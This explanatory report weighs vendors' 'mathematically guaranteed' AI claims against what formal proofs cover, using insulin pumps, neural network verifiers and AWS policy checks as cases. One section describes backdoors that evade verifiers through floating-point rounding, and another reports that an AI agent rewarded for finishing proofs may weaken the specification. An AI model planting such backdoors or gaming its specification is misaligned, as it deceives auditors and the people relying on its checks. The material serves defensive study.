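# Can "mathematically guaranteed" AI satisfy auditors and regulators?

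## What a mathematical guarantee covers and who must accept it

Some companies that sell AI systems, or safeguards for them, advertise a mathematical guarantee that the product is correct, safe or compliant with the law. The guarantee rests on a computer-checked proof in formal logic that some part of the product always behaves in a stated way. Most software comes with weaker evidence, because engineers run it on a sample of cases and fix what fails. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers have to satisfy auditors and regulators about the systems they use or sell, and vendors now offer these proofs as a way to do so.

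### What vendors say they have proved

Pramaana Labs (2026), a start-up that encodes tax law, clinical protocols and financial rules, announced that its system "will refuse to answer before it proves". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In *Formal Verification* (2025), Geerlings, chief executive of the AI company Dweve, imagines a manufacturer telling a regulator about the dose limit on an insulin pump: "Violation is not merely unlikely. It is logically impossible."

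Claims of a mathematical guarantee can be worded similarly but concern different things. Some proofs are about the AI model itself. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) contains a proof that when any neural network with a certain property sets drug doses, an overdose cannot occur in the modeled patient.

Pramaana and AWS make claims about individual answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), Pramaana's software restates a user's question as a formal claim and passes it to a proof engine, which returns either a proof or the rule that the answer breaks. Such a proof shows that the answer follows from the rules as somebody encoded them.

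Dweve's claim is about the code around the model. Geerlings writes that the company proves properties of the safety layers between the AI's suggestion and the machine that acts on it. It does not try to prove that the AI perceives the world correctly, because recognizing a human in an image is a matter of probability. Logos Research, a spin-out from Imperial College London, also works on code. Silverman reports in *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments* that the company wants AI-written programs to be reliable enough for algorithmic trading.

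Other claims concern an error rate. AWS promises mathematical guarantees and, in the same announcement, advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses. Such a percentage normally comes from running the product on examples, so it is test-based evidence even if the product contains a theorem prover. Pramaana's statement that it has never produced a "confidently wrong verified answer" describes its track record, and the company does not say how many answers that covers. It is possible to prove a limit on how often a system errs, but such a statistical guarantee holds only if the data meet stated assumptions.

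Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, complains that commercial tools for software correctness "often indulge in vague promises". Four terms help to pin the promises down:

- Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a system, as modeled, meets a stated property for every input covered.
- The specification is the exact statement of what the system must do. The proof is always a proof against that statement.
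- Soundness is the property of a checker that it never approves something false. Some vendors report soundness as a measured percentage, which is a different and weaker thing.
- The verification boundary is the line between the parts of a product that engineers have proved and the parts that they trust without proof.

### A pump that never exceeds its maximum dose

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and some wear a pump that doses it automatically based on glucose sensor readings. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system and notes that too much insulin can kill in hours, too little can kill in days, and a dose can't be taken back once delivered. A cap on the dose is therefore an obvious thing to prove.

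*AIDCare*, a prototype for diabetes care, contains a suitable formula. Its designers restrict it to a calculator under a clinician's supervision, but a pump could run the same arithmetic:

D = min( Dmax, max( 0, C/R + (G − T)/S − A ) )

Here C is the carbohydrate in the meal in grams, R the grams that one unit of insulin covers, G the glucose reading, T the target, S the amount by which one unit lowers glucose, and A the insulin still active from earlier doses. For example, if a patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and has an R of 10, a reading of 200 mg/dL, a target of 120, an S of 40 and one unit still active, the formula gives 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If the maximum is 10, the pump delivers 7.

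The specification is that D never exceeds Dmax. To prove it, call the result of the inner calculation x. If x is at most Dmax, then D equals x. If x is larger than Dmax, then D equals Dmax. Either way, D is within the limit. For example, if the sensor fails and shows 2,000, the inner calculation gives 52 units, but the pump still delivers only 10. The proof covers every combination of meal, reading and setting, which no test campaign could do.

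If the meal held 40 grams but the patient confirmed an estimate of 60, the pump gives 7 units when the right dose was 5. Each extra unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the patient ends at 40 mg/dL instead of 120, far below the 70 mg/dL at which hypoglycemia (dangerously low glucose) begins. The proof is still valid, because 7 is less than 10. A false sensor reading can do the same harm. If the meal estimate is right but the sensor shows 200 when the true glucose is 120, the patient again gets 7 units instead of 5 and ends at 40.

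The proof also doesn't show whether 10 units was a sensible maximum. Five units could seriously harm a small child whose glucose drops by 100 mg/dL per unit. The specification limits the size of each dose but not the number of doses, so a pump could deliver ten doses of 10 units in an hour and still satisfy it. A pump that never delivered insulin would also satisfy it.

The hardware can also fail. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists kinks, blockages and leaks in the tube and needle set that carries insulin into the body, any of which can leave the patient with less insulin than the software specified.

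Geerlings's imagined manufacturer tells the regulator that the pump will not overdose patients, and offers as evidence a proof that the dose has an upper bound. The proof does not establish the claim, because whether a dose within the bound is an overdose depends on the patient.

### Three questions that a proof leaves open

**Does the specification match what people need?** *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024) describes an analysis of the written requirements for a pain-relief pump, which gives a steady background flow of a drug plus extra doses when the patient presses a button. Before granting an extra dose, the pump had to add up the drug delivered over a set period and compare it with the maximum safe amount. Shortly after start-up, that period included time before the pump was running, when delivery was zero, so the patient could get enough extra doses to come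 close to the maximum. The background flow then carried the total past it, because the requirements included no check during background flow. Code proven to meet every requirement would still have overdosed the patient. The people who wrote the requirements confirmed that they had left out the check by accident.

A specification can also be empty, meaning that nothing can satisfy its conditions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to translate into formal logic the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

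**Does the mathematical model match the real system?** The two-case proof above treats doses as ordinary numbers. Computers also have a value called "not a number", which results from dividing zero by zero. In some programming languages, the smaller of 10 and "not a number" is "not a number". A pump with blank settings could produce this value, and the proof would not apply.

Larger versions of this gap are common. *A Model-Based Approach to Support Validation of Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* had to rebuild an insulin pump model in a second design tool because the first did not support formal verification, so the results hold for the rebuilt version. Venugopalan and colleagues verified their dosing code in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, but the app that patients use runs in Swift. Dafny cannot generate Swift, so the team copied the code across by hand, line by line, and added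 unit tests to catch mistakes. The exercise exposed nine bugs, none of them in the core dosing algorithms, which were correct. The bugs were in places such as user settings, which had subtle effects on the dosing.

The same team also had to model the human body, and could measure when the model was wrong. Their software compares the expected change in glucose with the observed one and stops insulin when the patient's glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected. Over 90 days with one user, the readings failed this check 9% of the time. The researchers reviewed one week of data with that user and found that exercise explained every episode of half an hour or longer. The proof about the code was sound throughout, but its model of the body was sometimes wrong, so the software needed a run-time check to handle those cases.

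People have fairly good reason to trust the software that checks a proof. Leo de Moura, who created the widely used proof language Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users need to trust only Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have been formally verified.

Assumptions are harder, because a checker accepts them as given. The drug-dosing proof in *Vancomycert* (2026) covers patients within a specified clinical range, and it takes as an axiom a fact about the neural network that a separate tool established. The final checker would not detect a mistake by that tool. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the phone's operating system, the glucose sensor and the pump hardware are free of attacks. These assumptions are reasonable, but they lie outside the verification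 boundary, so someone has to support each one with other evidence.

*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artificial organs whose contributors include staff of a verification company, concedes that proof does not eliminate the gaps but argues that it makes them visible. In a process that relies only on testing, nobody has a list of what went unexamined. With a proof, the manufacturer can keep a register of assumptions and unproven properties, put it in the safety file and monitor the doubtful items while the device is in use. This helps an auditor or regulator, provided the vendor hands over the register along with the proof.

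### Who has to be convinced

"Regulators" is a loose word for several kinds of reviewer, who decide different things:

- An internal validator works for the company that builds or uses the system, but independently of the team that developed it. The validator decides whether the system is fit for its intended use and what limits to place on it.
- A product regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a manufacturer may put the product on the market.
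- A conformity assessor checks a product against legal requirements before sale. In the European Union, private organizations that governments designate, known as notified bodies, do this for most medical devices above the lowest risk class.
- A financial supervisor, such as the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank, oversees the bank as a whole. It usually judges whether the bank controls the risks of its AI tools, and can order changes if it does not.
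- An external auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts or controls, and needs enough evidence for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence.

For the insulin pump, the validator would want to know who chose the 10-unit cap and on what clinical grounds. The FDA or a notified body would assess the safety of the whole device, in which the cap is one risk control among many. When a bank buys a tool for checking compliance, its supervisor and auditor will question the bank, which can answer only if the vendor discloses the specification and the verification boundary.

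People who sell verification disagree about how much a proof helps satisfy these reviewers. Geerlings calls a proof the only way to satisfy them and says it cuts approval time from 3–5 years to 6–18 months, but names no device that a regulator approved on that basis. Malhotra and colleagues more modestly fit proofs into the steps of IEC 62304, the software standard that device makers already follow, and keep the unit tests. In the same paper, a quality specialist from the manufacturer Baxter Healthcare treats a proof as additional evidence in a file that still needs hazard analysis and validation results.

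### Why these claims have multiplied in 2026

Proofs used to be too expensive for most products. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines whose proof took years of expert work. Language models have lowered the cost because they can search for a proof by trial and error. Their failed attempts don't matter, since the checker rejects every invalid proof. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

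Start-ups now sell mathematical guarantees. At London-based Sequent, which raised $2.2 million in November, engineers state a safety rule in plain language, an AI looks for a proof, and HOL4, a checker that uses no AI, accepts or rejects it (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Its first paying customer is the cryptocurrency exchange Curve. For one type of Curve deposit pool, Sequent proved a limit on what any single user can extract at the depositors' expense, and the limit holds for every possible sequence of actions.

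A proof about source code alone does not cover flaws in the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the machine. The company's chief executive, Charles Cooper, had accidentally introduced such a flaw into a compiler, and in 2023 attackers used it to drain more than $60 million from Curve and other projects.

&Truth raised $70 million in October to build similar tools on Lean. The company estimates that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100 (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). It published no benchmarks for either figure. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sergey, says trust should rest on "independently checkable proof, not any company's word, including ours".

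Specifications are still hard to get right even when proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, say that writing the specification and the model is now the bottleneck. They also warn that if an AI agent writes both the specification and the proof, and its reward depends on finishing the proof, it has an incentive to weaken the specification until the proof goes through.

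## Proofs about how a neural network responds

The drug-dosing proof in *Vancomycert* assumes a fact about a neural network that a separate tool, called a neural network verifier, had to establish. Establishing such a fact is harder than proving a dose cap, because a programmer wrote the cap as a formula and anyone can follow why it works. A network's behavior comes from training, which adjusts thousands or billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights). Nobody can tell what rules the network follows by reading those numbers, so the verifier has to work through the arithmetic.

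### Stating the property

A proof about a network needs a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have everywhere in that region. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input x don't change the predicted class:

for all x' with ||x' − x|| ≤ ε, class(x') = class(x)

With the usual measure of distance, each number in the input can change by at most ε. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same, go up one step or go down one step, the image has 3 to the power 3,072 versions, so testing them all is impossible.

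A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property, and proves the property by showing that none exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, distinguish complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which may return "unknown". Both kinds are supposed to be sound.

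Local robustness doesn't require the predicted class to be correct. If a network mistakes a tumor for healthy tissue, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every scan within a set distance of that one. The proof covers only scans that close to the ones someone chose to check, and a new patient's scan will normally be farther away.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

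Suppose an insulin pump contains a tiny network that takes two measurements, x1 and x2, and computes a score m. The pump sounds an alarm if m is above zero. The network has two hidden units, and each adds or subtracts the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − h2 − 1

When x1 is 3 and x2 is 2, h1 is 5, h2 is 1 and m is 3, so the alarm sounds. For ε = 1, the question is whether the alarm also sounds for every x1 from 2 to 4 and every x2 from 1 to 3.

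The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network:

- x1 + x2 lies between 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 + 3 = 7, so h1 lies between 3 and 7.
- x1 − x2 lies between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3. ReLU removes the negative part, so h2 lies between 0 and 3.
- m is therefore at least 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 and at most 7 − 0 − 1 = 6.

The lower bound is below zero, so this method can't prove that the alarm always sounds, even though it does (the true minimum of m is 1). The bound is loose because the method treats h1 and h2 as independent. They can't both be 3, because h1 is 3 only when x1 is 2, and h2 is 3 only when x1 is 4.

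The looseness of the bounds builds up in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds inside parts of some digit-recognition networks and compared the results with those of a tighter method. The final bounds differed by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by 750 or more with six. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, says that techniques in this family "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though they work well in practice.

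A tighter method called CROWN writes the bounds as formulas in the original inputs, so that terms can cancel. In the example, h1 equals x1 + x2 because that sum is never negative. The other unit, h2, bends at zero, so CROWN replaces it with a straight line that is never below it, which gives h2 ≤ ¾ (x1 − x2 + 1). Substituting this gives m ≥ ¼ x1 + 1¾ x2 − 1¾. The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, where it equals 0.5, so the alarm always sounds.

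If the alarm needed a score above 0.8, a bound of 0.5 would not be enough. The verifier would then use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one:

- If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 2 x2 − 1, which is at least 1.
- If x1 is less than x2, then h2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 2.

Now the bound is exact. An SMT solver, a program that combines logic with arithmetic, can reach the same conclusion by contradiction. An engineer asks it to find permitted readings for which m ≤ 0. If x1 is at least x2, m ≤ 0 would require x2 ≤ 0.5, but x2 is at least 1. If x1 is less than x2, it would require x1 + x2 ≤ 1, but the sum is at least 3. No solution exists, so the property holds.

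Each unit that could fall on either side of zero may double the number of cases. Three hundred such units give up to 2 to the power 300 cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. With 16 boxes of width 0.5, plain intervals are enough to prove that the alarm sounds. This works when a network has only a few inputs, but halving each of an image's 3,072 inputs just once would give 2 to the power 3,072 boxes.

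### What verifiers managed in 2026

Researchers hold an annual competition where the organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the main track. The track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets the year before.

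| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers, including violations claimed without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
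| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, proving the property in 59% of cases and finding a counterexample in 35%. Several problem sets deliberately include false properties to catch tools that wrongly approve them.

The problems varied a great deal in size and difficulty:

- ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished.
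- The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of them allowed a change to a single pixel and others to the whole image.
- Collins Aerospace, which also took part in ForMuLA, a study of formal methods with the European aviation regulator EASA, supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Seven tools settled all 62 properties, such as whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a measurement changes.
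- On three traffic-sign networks, no tool proved anything. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, although the best of these networks recognizes 96% of German signs in ordinary tests.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When each color value could change by up to 2/255, a typical network trained this way classified 84% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66%. At 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

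#### How far to trust the verifiers

The table's totals for wrong answers combine false proofs with violations reported without a valid counterexample, because the organizers penalize both. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

Some false proofs could also go unnoticed. ACT reported that it had proved all 200 problems in one set, while the winner proved 123. The set's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT received full marks and may be right, but the scoring can't confirm this. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs, even though it reaches such results by sampling and its developer therefore calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

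Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, although its team built it in two months, mostly by prompting an AI coding tool. An auditor would be better served by a proof that a small independent checker can confirm, as Lean's kernel does, because neither the score nor the way the team wrote the code is a good basis for trust. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal, but the competition doesn't require them yet.

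### The distance to language models

Most commercial claims in 2026 concern products built on language models. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify because it multiplies its internal values together and applies more complicated functions than ReLU. The 200 problems on which ACT and the winner disagreed involve two transformers that classify images. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make them verifiable at all, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

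By comparison, Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verification job between two graphics processors and halved the peak memory on each, but the bounds became much looser on deeper networks. Another way of splitting the job left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39%. These gains are useful but small next to a gap of several thousand times. For larger networks, tools such as NNV can switch to statistical methods, whose guarantees hold only with a stated probability. Randomized smoothing gives the same kind of guarantee.

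It is also hard to specify what properties a language model should satisfy. The competition's closest problem set, safeNLP, uses classifiers that detect when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. It did so for 418 of 1,080 boxes, and the other 662 contained counterexamples.

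Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. A user can also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The verification covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to simpler machines that mathematicians understand well, in order to predict what a given architecture can and cannot compute. Such a result describes the architecture, so a vendor couldn't use it to show that a particular chatbot follows a particular rule.

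### Proofs over real numbers and computers that round

Most proofs about networks treat every quantity as a real number with unlimited digits. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0 in the common 64-bit format, because adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of additions can differ between machines and even between runs. If the true score is just above zero, the computed score may be below zero.

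Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen without any tampering with the network. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. Their method had three steps:

1. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Dimming it by another ten-millionth would have lost the proof.
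2. They made the verifier's test very slightly stricter, so that it produced a near-counterexample.
3. They made random changes of up to two ten-millionths to that image until the real software misclassified it.

In tests, five standard implementations of the same network, running on ordinary processors and graphics processors, each misclassified some images even though the verifier had reported that no such images existed.

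These failures occur at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and finding them takes a deliberate search. A manufacturer could protect itself by proving that the score stays above zero by more than the possible rounding error. In the pump example, the score never falls below 1, which is well above that error.

An attacker who can design the network has more options. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), chose weights that caused rounding errors inside the verifier's own optimization software. This let them hide a backdoor, a planted fault that an attacker can set off, in a network that the verifier approved. They also found that changing the weights by a tiny amount before verification is a simple defense against this attack. Szász and colleagues tried a network of this type on eight verifier set-ups, of which three missed the backdoor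 and five caught it.

Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that don't depend on any error in the verifier's arithmetic. They added a small detector to a digit classifier, and the detector responds to the computer running the network. One version adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts it. In that order the answer is 512. If the computer starts with the large number, each 1 is rounded away and the answer is 0, which makes the network misclassify digits. Another version detects whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

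The team ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 digits, and all ten missed both backdoors. The one that detects number format is more worrying because it worked in practice. The network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. The backdoor with 512 ones never triggered in the eight computing environments the team tried, though nothing rules out its triggering in others.

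Even a small change in deployment can matter. With an easier backdoor, which all ten set-ups detected, the network got 0.11% of digits right on one graphics processor when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

An honest developer wouldn't plant such a detector, but a hospital or bank that buys a network can't assume its supplier is honest. One remedy is to verify the exact computation that will run, with a fixed order of operations, number format and rounding rule. Another is to use whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, which avoids most of the problem. In either case, the manufacturer should record the hardware, software version and batch size the proof covers, and verify again when any of them changes.

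### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It asks the assessor to define a bounded region of inputs, state a precise criterion and choose a method that suits the type of network. It covers four kinds of property:

- Stability means that the output stays the same, or within set limits, across the region.
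- Sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input.
- Relevance is whether the parts of the input that drive the decision are ones a person would expect to matter.
- Reachability applies to a network that acts on its surroundings, and concerns whether it can end up in a given state, such as a collision.

The standard covers a network's design, validation, deployment and monitoring in use, so an assessor may have to repeat the analysis when operating conditions change.

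It lets the manufacturer choose the minimum ε and the required share of inputs with proofs, and these choices can make a result look better than it is. In one VNN-COMP problem set, about indoor robots that recognize objects, several tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the properties cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A reviewer of a real robot would want to compare those distances and angles with how far its camera shakes.

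### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose proving far more than robustness. They say an AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system stays within them, or that the probability of a violation stays below a limit. For the insulin pump, this would mean modeling the patient's body and proving that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, which is much closer to what a regulator cares about than a cap on each dose. They argue that above a certain level of risk, developers should have to show that such guarantees hold.

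Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear are physical and social. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

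Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, there is not even a specification, because a true statement or a real photograph can mislead people when taken out of context.

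Omohundro accepts most of the specific points but draws a different conclusion. He replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He notes that the known laws of physics cover everyday conditions and that each branch of engineering already has its own formal models. He also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce and to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026.

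He was right about how much work proofs take, as the 123 verified software libraries from Anthropic and Theorem show. The laws of physics are less help, because nobody can calculate a patient's reaction to insulin from particle physics, and engineers mostly rely on approximations that they have checked by measurement.

The disagreement is smaller when the claim is narrow. A DNA synthesizer can refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens without a model of the human body. Its maker could prove that the software correctly compares each order with the list, but biologists would have to judge whether the list is good enough. Omohundro describes his own aim similarly, as protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attack.

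Even for software, proving that a program does its own job is much easier than proving that it never harms anything else. To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database, its developer would need an exact description of that database, including the flaw.

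## Proofs that an AI's answer follows written rules

Nobody can yet prove much about a language model with billions of parameters, but a company can check each of its answers. AWS was the first large cloud provider to sell a tool for this, Automated Reasoning checks, which it released in full in August 2025 with the accounting firm PwC as a launch partner. A bank or airline supplies its written policy, and the tool checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from it.

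### From a policy document to a verdict

The policy starts as ordinary text, which the tool has to translate into formal logic. Doing this by machine is called autoformalization. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how AWS's system works:

1. A language model reads the document in pieces and writes down variables, such as a credit score, and rules that connect them. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
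2. A person reviews the rules, in formal notation or in structured English, and corrects them. This step is optional.
3. When a customer asks a question and the chatbot answers, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts the customer gave) and a conclusion (what the chatbot claimed). By default, all three translations must agree in meaning.
4. An SMT solver, the kind of program that can settle the pump alarm example, compares the conclusion with the rules.

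The result is "valid" if the conclusion follows from the rules and premises, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it is consistent with them but doesn't follow from them. The bank can also get a result that means the premises contradict the rules, the three translations disagree, or no variable matches the text.

For the review, the software generates scenarios, and a person judges whether each could happen under the policy. The software also links every rule to the sentences that support it and scores how well the rules cover the document. Since June 2026, it has been able to revise the rules until they pass the customer's own tests, which helps only if the tests are good. AWS acknowledges in its announcement of that feature, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the quality of results "depends on how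 well a policy is defined".

### A mortgage rule with the right threshold and the wrong one

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates the product on a mortgage-approval policy. A simplified policy might say that applicants qualify for a conventional mortgage if their credit score is at least 680 and they put down at least 20% of the price, and that nobody else qualifies. In logic:

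eligible = (score ≥ 680) and (down payment ≥ 0.20 × price)

Suppose a customer with a score of 650 wants to buy a $400,000 house with $100,000 down, and the chatbot tells her she qualifies. Her down payment is 25%, which is enough, but her score is below the required 680. The solver returns "invalid" and cites the rule.

If another customer mentions only the price and a score of 700, the same answer is "satisfiable". The solver gives one scenario in which the answer is true, such as an $80,000 down payment, and one in which it is false, such as a $60,000 down payment.

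Suppose the document also sets a threshold of 620 for insured mortgages, and the language model attached that number to the wrong rule. The first customer's score of 650 is above 620 and the $100,000 down payment is above $80,000, so the solver correctly applies the faulty rule and returns "valid". The bank now has a proof that an unqualified customer qualifies, and it will get the same proof for every applicant with a score from 620 to 679 and a large enough down payment.

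Requiring three models to agree doesn't catch this error, because they translate the customer's conversation, not the policy. Testing catches it only if someone tries a score whose result differs between the two thresholds. Scores of 600 and 700, for example, each get the same result under both.

The translation of the conversation can also contain errors. If a customer writes that her score was 700 before a missed payment and is 650 now, and the translation records her score as 700, the solver returns "valid" even if the rule is correct. Using three models does offer some protection against this, because all three would have to make the same mistake.

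Only the solver's step is mathematically guaranteed, because the translations of the policy and of each answer are judgments by language models. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as "mathematically sound" but notes that translation of the conversation "may contain errors". A person can check the translated policy once, but nobody checks the translation of each answer.

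An and colleagues found an error in a language model's translation of Ryanair's refund policy into rules. The policy first says that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The model turned the first sentence into a rule without exceptions, which conflicted with another rule that gives a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. The solver detected the conflict when a test question involved both rules. A wrong threshold such as 620 is harder to find because it doesn't contradict another rule.

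### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. The 2025 launch post claimed both "up to 99% verification accuracy" and "provable assurance" in one sentence, and AWS still combined the two claims in June 2026. The proof covers only the solver's step, while the percentage is test-based evidence about the whole product. Neither the launch post nor the June announcement explains how AWS measured that percentage.

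The closest published figure is for soundness, which An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, measure as a percentage:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The team tested the system on 563 pairs of questions and answers, 377 with correct answers and 186 with faulty ones. The pairs came from ConditionalQA, a research dataset of questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. The team created most of the faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing yes to no. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the machine-written rules beforehand.

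The system made 10 wrong approvals, so its soundness was 99.4%. The same test also produced less flattering numbers:

- It confirmed 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%, and failed to confirm the other 85%.
- Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.
- It sorted answers correctly into valid and not valid 42.4% of the time.

A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this benchmark. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a system for withholding approval, so they also report the share of correct answers confirmed. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. An auditor looking at an approved answer wants to know instead how often approvals are right, which is 94.4% of the time.

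| Method | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Correct answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
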